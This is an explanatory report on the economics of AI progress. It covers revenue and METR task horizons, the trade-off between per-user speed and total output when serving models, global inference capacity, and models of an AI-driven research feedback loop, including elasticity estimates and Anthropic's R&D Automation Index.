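Revenue is one clue to the value of the latest gains in capability. It grew 4.2-fold in the year to October 2026, somewhat faster than training costs have grown over the long run, while the ECI rose at its usual pace. Customers were evidently willing to pay much more for each further improvement. But companies can also sell more as people learn to use existing models, so revenue may overstate the value of the latest gains.

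### From test tasks to real work

METR's tasks are mostly well-defined software problems that a computer can score. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are so unrealistic, and the sample of people who attempted them so small and biased, that the horizon is almost no guide to whether AI will replace workers. The measurements are also imprecise. According to Lee, METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours because the model solved some of the hardest tasks, leaving too few to measure its limits.

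In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). They added much longer tasks and found that progress was still exponential on some of them, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) cites a press report of a time horizon of about one working week and a doubling time of 3.6 months.

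Models did much worse on work that requires judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If such work limits how much a company can delegate to models, their ability to complete longer checkable tasks will be worth less than it appears.

The most direct comparison comes from Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, which uses data from OpenAI and Google on real research tasks. At an 80 percent success rate, the models could handle tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after Naam adjusted for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, and about 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on the ECI and METR's benchmark were 33 and 41 times as long.

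Part of that gap arises because METR times people who are new to a project, and an expert who knows it well may be up to ten times faster. A constant gap would matter little in the long run, because a 33-fold difference is only five doublings, or about 20 months at the benchmark's pace.

The growth rate matters more. Naam finds that OpenAI's real-task horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than expected from the benchmark trend. If that continues, equal steps on the ECI add less to real research than METR's horizon suggests, and the argument for growing value is much weaker. However, four months is a short period, and researchers may have given the models harder work as the models improved, which would hide some of the progress.

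Evidence from Anthropic points the other way. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined the company's own version of the ECI. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this and attributed most of the acceleration to AI's help with research. If so, the latest improvements were useful enough to speed up the ones that followed. Outsiders can't verify this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Naam also cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration.

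## Serving AI models: speed for each user and total output

Once developers have trained a model, they run it for customers, which engineers call serving or inference. Chip designers had to choose between one fast core and several slower ones, and companies that serve AI models face a similar choice. The same machine can write a few answers quickly or many answers slowly. If each answer in progress counts as a unit, then

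total output = speed per user × number of users

The speed here is in tokens per second. A token is a short piece of text, such as a word or part of a word.

### How a model reads and writes

A prompt contains the user's question and perhaps some documents or earlier messages. All of this is available at the start, so the chips can process its tokens in parallel. They have to generate the answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it.

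Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) calculates what this means for Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion adjustable numbers, or weights. At 4 bits each, the weights take up 500 gigabytes. To write a token, the machine has to move the weights from memory to its arithmetic circuits. The rate at which it can do so is its memory bandwidth. A rack of 72 of Nvidia's GB200 chips has a bandwidth of 576 terabytes per second, so moving the weights once takes

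500 gigabytes / 576 terabytes per second ≈ 0.87 milliseconds

An answer of 1,000 tokens requires 1,000 such passes, which take 868 milliseconds. A prompt of 8,000 tokens requires only one pass, and the arithmetic for it takes about a millisecond. The rack can therefore process a prompt eight times as long as the answer in about a thousandth of the time.

While the rack is writing for one user, its arithmetic circuits are mostly idle. Operators fill the idle time by batching, which means writing the next token for many users in the same pass. The rack moves the weights once and uses them for everyone, so another user adds very little to the time. (Kimi uses only some of its weights for any one token, so with fewer than about 100 users the rack can leave some of them in memory. The formula below ignores this saving.)

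### One rack with different numbers of users

Suppose *B* users each send a prompt of 8,000 tokens and receive an answer of 1,000. For each user, the rack stores intermediate results for all the earlier tokens, known as the KV cache, and reads them again for every new token. Over the whole answer, moving data takes 869 + 0.5B milliseconds. The arithmetic takes 1.5B milliseconds, about two-thirds of it for the prompts. The rack can do both at once if it works on the next group's prompts while it writes the current group's answers, so the slower activity sets the pace:

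cycle time = the larger of 869 + 0.5B and 1.5B milliseconds

The table's last two columns allow for the inefficiencies of real machines.

| Users | Cycle time | Tokens per second for each user | Total tokens per second | For each user, corrected | Total, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.92 s | 1,088 | 109,000 | 124 | 12,000 |
| 869 | 1.30 s | 767 | 667,000 | 107 | 93,000 |
| 2,000 | 3.00 s | 333 | 667,000 | 89 | 178,000 |

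In the uncorrected version, going from 100 to 869 users multiplies total output by six and reduces each user's speed by only 30 percent. Above 869 users, the arithmetic takes longer than moving the data, so total output stays the same and doubling the number of users halves each user's speed.

Epoch AI compared a fuller version of this calculation with 111 test runs of a closely related model to see how far real machines fall short. The calculation fit the test runs best with chips reaching 65 percent of their rated arithmetic speed and 30 percent of their rated bandwidth, and losing 5 milliseconds per token to fixed delays such as communication. Applying those three corrections to the formula gives the last two columns. The fixed delay adds five seconds to a 1,000-token answer regardless of the number of users, so a nearly empty rack is much slower than its ratings suggest. With the corrections,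 total output rises with every added user, because more users share the same delay. It reaches about 290,000 tokens per second with 4,500 users and can't exceed about 433,000, the limit set by the chips' arithmetic speed.

Epoch AI's own estimate adds a technique for generating several tokens per pass and assumes the rack serves as many users as it can while giving each at least 35 tokens per second. Under these assumptions, the corrections lower the rack's estimated output from 640,000 to 400,000 tokens per second.

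Measured speeds show the same trade-off. Morph's *InferenceX, explained* reports that another large model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, generated 216 tokens per second for a single user on Nvidia's B300 chips. With 64 users on the older B200, each user got 40 tokens per second, for a total of 2,560, and waited 4.25 seconds for the first token instead of 0.35. The comparison is rough because the chips differ. In May 2026, Epoch AI spot-checked commercial services and measured about 30 to 35 tokens per second for GPT-5.5, 40 to 45 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 50 to 60 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

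### Using more chips for each answer

An operator can also speed up an answer by dividing the model among more chips. *Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025) starts from a rule under which this would cost very little. The main calculation in a language model is matrix multiplication, which engineers can divide along three dimensions. Halving it along all three produces eight pieces, each with an eighth of the arithmetic but a quarter of the data, because the matrices have only two dimensions.

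If moving data is the bottleneck, eight times as many chips produce an answer in a quarter of the time. Each chip does half as much useful arithmetic per second, so utilization halves and the cost per token doubles. Three such eightfold increases would use 512 times as many chips and produce answers 64 times as fast, at eight times the cost per token.

Network delay prevents this. The chips have to combine their results several times in each of the model's layers, and every exchange takes a minimum time however little data they send. In Erdil's simplest version, with *G* chips,

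time per token = exchanges × 2 microseconds × (√G − 1) + (time for one chip to read the weights) / G

For example, Meta's Llama 3 70B has 80 layers with four exchanges each, or 320 in total. A single H100 would take about 42 milliseconds to read the model's weights, stored at 16 bits each.

| H100s | Reading the weights | Network delay | Tokens per second for one user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.4 ms | 0 | 24 |
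| 8 | 5.3 ms | 1.2 ms | 155 |
| 26 | 1.6 ms | 2.6 ms | 235 |
| 100 | 0.4 ms | 5.8 ms | 162 |

Beyond 26 chips, the added network delay exceeds the time saved, so more chips make the answer slower even if money is no object.

Newer chips raise this limit by much less than their gain in rated speed. Erdil's full model, which includes more of the delays in a real network, gives a maximum of 105 tokens per second on Nvidia's V100s and 152 on H100s for the same language model with 8-bit weights. The H100's rated speed is 7.9 times the V100's, but the maximum rose by only 45 percent. The number of chips needed to reach the maximum changed more, falling from 102 to 24. Most of the gain in chip speed therefore went into serving more users with the same number of chips.

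Faster memory has a limited effect for the same reason. Erdil estimates that doubling the memory bandwidth shortens the time per token by around 20 percent or less when prompts are short. In 2024, Groq's specialized chips each had up to 80 terabytes per second of bandwidth, 24 times as much as an H100, but Groq's service was only two to three times as fast as the fastest service on Nvidia chips.

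Speculative decoding gets around the one-token-at-a-time rule by using idle arithmetic. A small model quickly suggests several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. It keeps the suggestions up to the first one it rejects, then supplies its own token at that point. Erdil's rejection rule gives every possible answer the same probability as if the large model had written it alone. If each suggestion has an 80 percent chance of acceptance and the small model makes four at a time, an average pass produces about three tokens:

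(1 − 0.8⁴) / (1 − 0.8) ≈ 2.95

If a pass of the small model takes 5 percent as long as a pass of the large one, answers come about 2.5 times as fast. In Erdil's calculations for Llama 3.1 405B, the technique raises the speed from 35 to 71 tokens per second and the cost by 12 percent. It helps less as the number of users grows, because a large batch leaves little arithmetic capacity idle.

### What speed costs

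With 8-bit weights and speculative decoding, Erdil's model gives a maximum speed of 122 tokens per second for Llama 3.1 405B, with 48 H100s serving a single user. At his assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, that is about $220 per million tokens. Eight H100s could instead serve 58 users at 61 tokens per second each, for $1.31 per million tokens. Doubling the speed therefore raises the cost per token about 170-fold. Nobody would run a service with only one user on the 48 chips, since adding a few more would slow the first only slightly and spread the cost among them.

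Erdil also estimated how much customers valued speed by asking which preferences would lead providers to choose the speeds they offered in 2024. Those speeds fit best if a token's value rose with about the cube of speed, so that customers would pay up to eight times as much for tokens that arrived twice as fast. This evidence is indirect, as providers may have chosen their speeds for technical reasons or copied one another. If the estimate is right, companies had good reason to give up a lot of total output for faster answers.

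### Long conversations

Batching works because users share the model's weights, but each user has a separate KV cache. For Kimi K2.6, the cache takes about 280 megabytes at 8,000 tokens and 4.5 gigabytes at 128,000. At the longer length, the combined caches of 112 users are larger than the model. Beyond that point, each additional user increases the time spent reading memory almost as much as the output, so batching gains little.

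A model's design strongly affects how long the machine spends reading caches. With 100,000 tokens of context, Mistral Large 2 needs a 36-gigabyte cache for each user, so with more than seven users the machine spends longer reading caches than weights. Reading the cache alone costs $6.06 per million tokens on H100s at Erdil's price. DeepSeek-V3 compresses its cache to a sixth of the size, which cuts the time spent reading it as much as a sixfold increase in bandwidth would, but requires more arithmetic.

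Long contexts are normal for AI agents, which work through a task in many steps using tools such as a code editor. Each step adds a little to a long history that otherwise stays the same, so operators keep the cache and process only the new part. According to SemiAnalysis, this strains memory and the links between machines. Operators have to send each request to a machine that already holds its cache or move the cache to another machine, and they have to use slower storage when the fast memory is full.

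### The world's capacity and the demand for it

By the end of 2025, Nvidia had sold enough GB200 and GB300 chips for about 48,000 racks, roughly 40 percent of the world's AI computing capacity. Epoch AI estimates how many tokens per second these racks could produce if they all ran Kimi K2.6. Dividing that total by the minimum speed of 35 tokens per second for each user gives the number of users they could serve at once.

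| Tokens in prompt and answer | Total tokens written per second | Users at 35 tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 and 1,000 | 20 billion | 570 million |
| 25,000 and 1,000 | 6 billion | 170 million |
| 128,000 and 1,000 | 500 million | 14 million |

A prompt 16 times as long cuts output 40-fold, because the arithmetic needed to compare each token with all the earlier ones grows with the square of the prompt's length. The last row is probably too low for agents, since Epoch AI treated every request as a new prompt and agents can reuse most of their cache. Smaller models would raise all the figures. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports an upper bound of nearly 2 billion on the number of AI agents that could soon exist, assuming they run on cheap models.

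Epoch AI expected this capacity to grow 3.4-fold a year, the same rate as arithmetic, because the slower of arithmetic and memory bandwidth eventually becomes the bottleneck. Memory bandwidth was growing 4.1-fold a year.

Demand is harder to measure. Google said it was processing 1.2 billion tokens per second, and the publication Exponential View estimated about 5 billion for all providers. Both figures had grown roughly tenfold in a year. They include prompts as well as answers, and many of the tokens are processed by models much smaller than Kimi K2.6, so the world's chips could probably have met all of this demand in early 2026.

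Epoch AI also considered what would happen if every software engineer who uses AI daily used it as heavily as staff at Meta or Apple. About 14 million engineers would each generate 1 million to 25 million tokens a day, or 200 million to 4 billion tokens per second in total. The chips could meet the upper figure with prompts of 25,000 tokens, but not with prompts of 128,000.

If demand grew tenfold a year and capacity 3.4-fold, the ratio of demand to capacity would grow 2.9-fold a year. For the medium-length prompts, demand would catch up with capacity in five months to about three years. A 20-fold uncertainty in today's demand therefore changes the date by less than three years, and the growth rates affect the date at least as much.

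Some users are increasing their consumption much faster than tenfold a year. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's median researcher used $2,400 worth of coding agents a day at list prices in October, up 62 percent in a month. Growth at that pace would exceed 300-fold in a year, so it can't last long. The researchers' usage is also a poor guide to that of ordinary customers, who have to pay for what they use.

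When demand outgrows supply, providers can raise prices, slow down answers or turn some users away. Anthropic has already reduced usage limits at busy hours. Epoch AI expects large models to get more expensive and everyday users to move to smaller ones, which are improving quickly enough that these users don't have to give up any capability.

### Why capacity for agents grew faster than computing capacity

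*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced the Inference Performance Index to account for memory and communication, which FLOP/s ratings leave out. The index estimates how many agent requests a chip can serve at once if each has 262,000 tokens in its cache and adds about 1,000 more.

In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li combined the index with chip sales and estimated that capacity for agentic inference grew 4.6-fold, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* gives a 90 percent interval of 4.2 to 5.1 for the 4.6-fold estimate, based on uncertainty about how many chips of each type companies sold. On a logarithmic scale, growth in computing capacity explains 63 percent of the increase in inference capacity. The other 37 percent came from chips that serve more agents for the same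 rated computing capacity.

Most of those chips were from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which supplied 73 percent of the capacity for agents in mid-2026 but only half of the peak computing capacity. Blackwell chips therefore had 2.7 times as much capacity for agents per unit of peak computing capacity as the other chips.

Even this index doesn't fully measure how useful the capacity is. For example, a GB300 rack has 20.7 terabytes of memory and a GB200 rack has 13.4, but their bandwidth is the same. With Kimi K2.6 and a 262,000-token cache for each user, the GB300 rack has room for about 2,200 users and the GB200 rack for about 1,400. If both racks were full and ran at their rated bandwidth, each user would get at most 28 tokens per second on the GB300 rack and 43 on the GB200 rack. Each rack would produce about 60,000 tokens per second, so the extra memory would let more people use the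 rack at once but wouldn't increase its total output.

A count of simultaneous users is therefore more informative when it states the minimum speed each user gets. The benchmark AA-AgentPerf counts how many coding agents a system can support when each must run at a required speed, such as 20 or 60 tokens per second. By this measure, Nvidia says its GB300 system can run up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as its H200 system. Li's index gives a ratio of eight, measured per chip. The two measures use different workloads and units, and Nvidia has an incentive to choose the most favorable comparison.

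The index also assumes that software uses every chip equally well. In a test with the model Kimi K3, a GB300 achieved about half the output that the index predicts. The growth rate is unaffected if every chip falls short by half, but if only Blackwell chips do, total capacity in mid-2026 was 36 percent lower than estimated, and growth could have been as low as 2.9-fold. That is well outside the published interval, which covers only uncertainty about sales.

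### When speed matters more than total output

The two DeepSeek V4 Pro tests show why total output matters for large batches of separate tasks. Suppose a law firm wants 10,000 separate summaries of 1,000 tokens each. Leaving aside the time to read the documents, the system serving 64 users at 40 tokens per second each would finish in about 65 minutes. The system serving one user at 216 tokens per second would need almost 13 hours.

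Suppose an agent has to write a million tokens for a single project, with each step depending on the last. The fast system takes 77 minutes and the slow one almost seven hours. The other 63 places on the slow system can't shorten that time unless someone can divide the project. The agent could use them to try each step in several ways, which might produce a better result if it can recognize the best attempt, but the project would still take at least as long. Many copies of a model can therefore speed up AI research more if the research is like the summaries than if it is like this project.

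Faster writing also can't shorten the time an agent spends waiting for its tools. AA-AgentPerf simulates this wait with a median delay of one second per tool call, according to Nvidia. Suppose an agent writes 200 tokens between calls. At 40 tokens per second, each round takes six seconds, five for writing and one for the tool. At 216 tokens per second, each round takes 1.9 seconds, so writing 5.4 times as fast makes the agent only about three times as fast. By Amdahl's law, even instant writing would make it at most six times as fast.

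## Automated AI research with many fast copies

The same chips can run a few fast copies of a model or many slow ones. The choice matters more if the copies do AI research, because their discoveries could improve the next generation of copies. Forecasters who study this possibility treat each copy as a unit. Unit speed is how fast a copy works compared with a person, and the unit count is the number of copies. Multiplying the two gives the amount of research labor.

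The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the two extremes in *Superintelligence* (2014). A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. Bostrom estimated that at 10,000 times human speed it could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds whose combined performance far exceeds that of any existing mind or organization. Each of those minds may think at ordinary speed.

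### Forecasts of copies and speed

The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, combines many copies with high speed, using assumed numbers for both. In March 2027 its fictional leading company runs 200,000 copies of a model, which together match 50,000 of the best human programmers working at 30 times normal speed. By September 2027 the company runs 300,000 copies of a better model at about 50 times human thinking speed.

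AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* defines a "superhuman coder" milestone. A company reaches it when 5 percent of its computing budget can run 30 times as many agents as the company has research engineers, and each agent finishes coding tasks 30 times as fast on average. The company then has 900 times its engineers' coding labor. Speed is measured by the time to finish a task, so the agents don't have to think 30 times as fast. The definition covers setting up experiments but not deciding which ones to run.

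A company with 1,000 research engineers would need 30,000 agents, about as many as Anthropic was running in August 2026. The required speed may be further off. People speak at roughly three tokens per second, so an agent 30 times as fast would produce about 100. The commercial services that Epoch AI checked in May 2026 produced 30 to 60. Text speed is only a rough guide to task speed, because an agent may take a more direct route than a person or waste time on mistakes.

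In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse focus on the number of copies. They estimate that companies could run 25 times as many copies each year at a given level of ability.

| Factor | Growth per year | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity for running models | 2.5-fold | Very rough estimate |
| Copies per unit of capacity | 10-fold | Inferred from falling prices |
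| Number of copies | 25-fold | Product of the first two |
| Further gains from methods applied after initial training | 3-fold | Informal estimate by Anthropic |
| Speed of each copy | No estimate | – |
| Human researchers | 4 percent | Estimate |

The tenfold figure comes from the fall in the price of AI-generated text. In late 2022, GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens. By early 2025, a faster model with a better score on a general knowledge test cost about $0.04. Prices also depend on profit margins, and a model that matches GPT-3.5 on one test may not match it at research. The 2.5-fold figure looks conservative, since the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025.

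According to MacAskill and Moorhouse, AI research labor is growing more than 500 times as fast as human research labor, at 2,400 percent a year compared with 4 percent. The ratio is about 80 if growth is measured logarithmically. Their forecast also assumes that AI will reach parity, meaning that AI systems can collectively do almost all the thinking that research requires. They consider this likely within two decades.

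A company with twice the computing capacity could give each automated researcher twice as much time for step-by-step reasoning, instead of running twice as many researchers. This works only up to a point, because network delays limit how much adding chips can speed up a single answer.

### More copies or faster ones

Suppose a research project takes a person 100 days, with 60 spent thinking and coding and 40 spent waiting for experiments. Each experiment depends on the one before it, and researchers work on other projects while they wait. The table assumes enough computing capacity for all the experiments.

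| Workforce | Time to finish one project | Projects finished per 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| One researcher at human speed | 100 days | 1.7 |
| 30 copies at human speed | 100 days | 50 |
| One copy at 30 times human speed | 42 days | 50 |
| 30 copies at 30 times human speed | 42 days | 1,500 |

Thirty copies finish as many projects as one copy running 30 times as fast, but the fast copy finishes each project sooner. Thirty copies that each run 30 times as fast finish 900 times as many projects, but they finish each one only 2.4 times as fast.

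Both effects matter if each generation of AI researchers builds on the work of the last. More copies let each generation try more ideas, and faster copies let the next generation start sooner. In this example, even infinitely fast copies would need 40 days for each project unless they found a way to run shorter experiments.

Adding copies also increases the risk of duplicated work. Suppose that, because of duplication, the value of a team's work rises only with the number of its members to the power of 3/4, and that speed causes no duplication. Then 900 copies at human speed are worth 164 researchers, while 30 copies at 30 times human speed are worth 385. Good coordination could narrow the gap.

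### The software feedback loop

So far, the number of copies has grown partly because companies bought more chips. MacAskill and Moorhouse also describe a software feedback loop that could work with a fixed number of chips. AI researchers improve algorithms, which lets the same chips run more or better AI researchers, who then improve the algorithms further.

The loop can weaken over time. In their example, the first generation of AI researchers doubles the performance of the next, but that generation improves its successor only 1.5-fold. Growth keeps accelerating only if each doubling of research effort more than doubles software performance. In the idea production function used earlier for chips, this means that λ, the effect of additional research, must be larger than β, the rate at which ideas get harder to find.

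Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimated λ/β for AI software in the same way as for chips, by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by that of research effort. In their data, both roughly tripled each year, so

λ/β ≈ ln 3 / ln 3 = 1

For chips, the same ratio was 5. A ratio of 1 is the boundary, where fully automated research with a fixed number of chips would produce steady exponential growth.

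Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* is slightly more optimistic about the ratio. It says that doubling research effort has generally more than doubled software performance, and it gives roughly even odds that AI would set off accelerating progress. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) interpret the earlier estimates in *Estimating Idea Production* as allowing a ratio above 1, but call the evidence imperfect and mixed.

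The ratio could also fall as AI researchers use up the easiest improvements. Suppose half the cost of training a model comes from a process they can make cheaper, and the other half from one they can't. Making the first process free would only double overall efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect growth spurts that end when the remaining costs come from parts of the work that AI can't improve. The whole system may still be very far from its limit. By one rough measure that MacAskill and Moorhouse cite, language models need about 100,000 times as much computation to learn as a person does.

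### When experiments need computing time

An AI researcher also needs chips for experiments, and better algorithms don't supply them. Whitfill and Wu tested whether more research labor can make up for a shortage of computing capacity. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, either input can largely replace the other, but if it is below 1, a shortage of one limits how much adding the other can raise output. The table shows how research output changes if labor rises 100-fold while computing capacity stays the same, assuming the two inputs start out equally important.

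| σ | Research output |
|---|---|
| 2.58 | about 35 times as high |
| 1 | 10 times as high |
| 0.5 | about twice as high |
| 0 | unchanged |

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the decisions of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, using 27 yearly observations. They compared changes in computing capacity per employee with changes in wages relative to the price of computing. σ is high if companies switch heavily to whichever input becomes cheaper.

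The first version of the estimate counts all research computing equally and gives a σ of 2.58. As computing became much cheaper relative to wages, companies used far more of it per employee. If this version is right, many AI researchers could make up for scarce chips, and an explosion would require only that λ exceed β.

The second version counts how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. Those models kept growing, so the cost of each experiment rose faster than wages even as computing got cheaper. This version gives a σ of −0.10. The economic model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that additional researchers achieve nothing without additional experiments. An explosion would then require ideas to become easier to find as algorithms improve, which Whitfill and Wu consider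 fairly implausible.

Even a σ of exactly 1 would make an explosion much less likely, because the ratio λ/β would have to exceed 1 divided by labor's share of research spending. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models. At that share, λ/β would have to exceed 3.

We can't tell from the data which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always one third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI has since estimated that only 10 percent of OpenAI's research and development computing that year went to final training runs, which would make research computing about nine times training compute. Using the wrong ratio would not bias the estimates if the true ratio stayed constant, but it could if the true ratio changed over time. The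 second version is especially vulnerable because the assumption keeps the number of large experiments constant from year to year.

AI researchers might also learn more from small experiments. If a test at a thousandth of full size predicts the full-size result, a company can run a thousand tests with the compute that one full-size test would use. In the second version, a fixed advantage of this kind doesn't change σ or the condition for an explosion, so AI researchers would have to keep getting better at predicting large results from small tests.

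Progress in algorithms might also slow if companies stopped increasing training compute. Cunningham and colleagues report that Gundlach and co-authors found algorithmic efficiency improved 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. But researchers may have favored methods that work best at large scale because they expected training runs to keep growing.

### Steps that wait for people and the physical world

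Software companies already provide evidence of what happens when AI speeds up one stage of work but people remain essential at the next. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. They combined public records with Microsoft's data on AI tool use between 2022 and 2026, and compared each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer in the same week one year earlier.

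| Stage | Output after adopting all three generations of AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times as high |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits rose 180 percent, but releases only 30 percent. This pattern fits an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, so review and coordination appear to limit how much of the extra code reaches users. On four app marketplaces, the number of new apps increased, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not.

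These results could understate the benefit, because a release may contain more improvements than it used to and the study excludes most software that companies write for their own use. They could also overstate it if developers adopt AI tools when they expect to be busy, but Demirer and colleagues found no such effect when they applied the same method to coding tools without AI.

Anthropic has run into a similar problem. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that the company's AI model, Claude, now produces so much code that human review has become the constraint.

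*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a formula for the most that research can speed up while some tasks still require people. If AI can do a share α of the tasks and σ is below 1, even unlimited AI labor can raise research capacity by a factor of at most

1 / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

People move to the tasks that AI can't do, so the limit rises as α rises.

| Share of tasks AI can do | σ = 0 | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 |
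|---|---|---|---|
| 26% | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| 90% | 10 | 22 | 100 |
| 99% | 100 | 460 | 10,000 |

Adding copies or making them faster can't raise these limits. The limits rise only if AI learns to do more of the tasks or more people do the remaining ones.

Outside AI research, the slow steps include physical work such as running drug trials and building pilot factories. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that compressing a century of technological progress into a decade would require about 600 times as much research effort by the end of that decade. Their conservative scenario gives a ten-million-fold increase. They accept that physical experiments would slow progress and allow for this by assuming ten times as much thinking would be needed.

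They offer several reasons why the delay might not be worse. Mathematics and computer science need few physical experiments. In other fields, AI researchers could reanalyze old data, use simulations and plan each experiment very carefully. Companies would also have strong incentives to build more laboratories and automate them with robots.

A tenfold allowance is enough only if thinking can replace most experiments and human decisions. If σ were 0.25, as in software development, AI would have to do more than 99 percent of the tasks for research capacity to grow 600-fold with a constant number of people. The forecast of a century of progress in a decade depends heavily on σ, which no one has measured for science as a whole.

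### What Anthropic has measured

In September 2026 Anthropic published its R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude does. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic examined Slack messages and other internal records and rated the work on a scale developed by Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, where AI has no role, to AL5, where it works without people.

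In August, 26 percent of the work was at AL4, up from below 1 percent in February. At AL4, Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90 percent was at AL3 or above, where Claude at least does large parts of a task under close direction, and none was at AL5. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports Anthropic's caution that no standard method exists and that using AI to judge AI-generated work carries risks.

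The index measures how work is divided, not how much faster it gets done. If the 26 percent took no human time, the gain would be at most 1.4-fold at a σ of 0 and 1.5-fold at a σ of 0.25, by the formula above. Claude's help with other tasks could add to that.

Anthropic also counted about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time on its most-used internal platform. Its monitoring system analyzed more than a billion agent decisions in August. If both figures cover the same agents, each agent made roughly one decision every 80 seconds. That rate doesn't measure how fast the agents work, because some decisions may require much more computation than others.

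Evidence on the overall pace is less direct. In a survey, Anthropic staff estimated that Mythos Preview, a version of Claude, made them about four times as productive. But Anthropic did not think this had doubled the pace of AI progress. In a passage quoted in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the company says a doubling would take an improvement about ten times larger.

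The essay disputes this conversion. Its author guesses that making everyone's labor five times as fast would double overall progress, and thinks that in another group's model, doubling progress would take a speedup of about eight times. If progress rises with a constant power of labor speed, a true fourfold gain in labor speed would make progress about 1.8 times as fast by the author's estimate, but only 1.3 times as fast by Anthropic's. METR later estimated, with a wide margin of error, that Anthropic's capability scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before.

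### Whether the loop can sustain itself

Cunningham and colleagues tried to calculate whether AI progress would keep accelerating if companies stopped adding people and chips. They assumed that doubling algorithmic efficiency raises a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) by about 4.5 points. If λ/β is 1, the loop sustains itself only if those points double research effort, which means each point must increase it by about 15 percent.

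Their rough estimate of the actual increase is 9 percent per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. If productivity has since risen fourfold, each point added about 9 percent. At that rate, doubling efficiency would increase research effort by only about 48 percent, so the next round would bring a smaller improvement.

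A feedback loop of that strength would still speed up progress while companies keep adding people and chips. In the long run, algorithms would improve about 2.3 times as fast as they would without the loop.

The result depends strongly on how fast algorithms have been improving. The table changes that rate and keeps the other assumptions the same.

| Improvement in algorithmic efficiency per year | λ/β | Increase in research effort needed per ECI point |
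|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (small models) | 0.4 | 42% |
| 3-fold (rate used by Cunningham and colleagues) | 1.0 | 15% |
| 6-fold (central estimate of Ho and colleagues) | 1.6 | 9% |
| 10-fold (a 2026 estimate for all training methods) | 2.1 | 7% |

At sixfold a year, the estimated 9 percent is almost exactly what the loop requires, and at tenfold it is more than enough. So the conclusion that AI progress is not yet sustaining its own acceleration is less certain than the gap between 9 and 15 percent suggests.

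But Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of only 1.4- to 2-fold. A twofold gain over the same 16 points would be about 4 percent per point, which is too low even for the last row.

The benefit of each additional point has probably been increasing. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. An average over the period since early 2025 may therefore understate how strong the loop is today.

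The calculation also leaves out revenue from better models, which companies can spend on more chips. Cunningham and colleagues expect this economic loop to be slower than the software loop, but it could relieve the shortage of experiments. Better algorithms let a company run more AI researchers on the chips it already has, while new chips can run both the researchers and their experiments.
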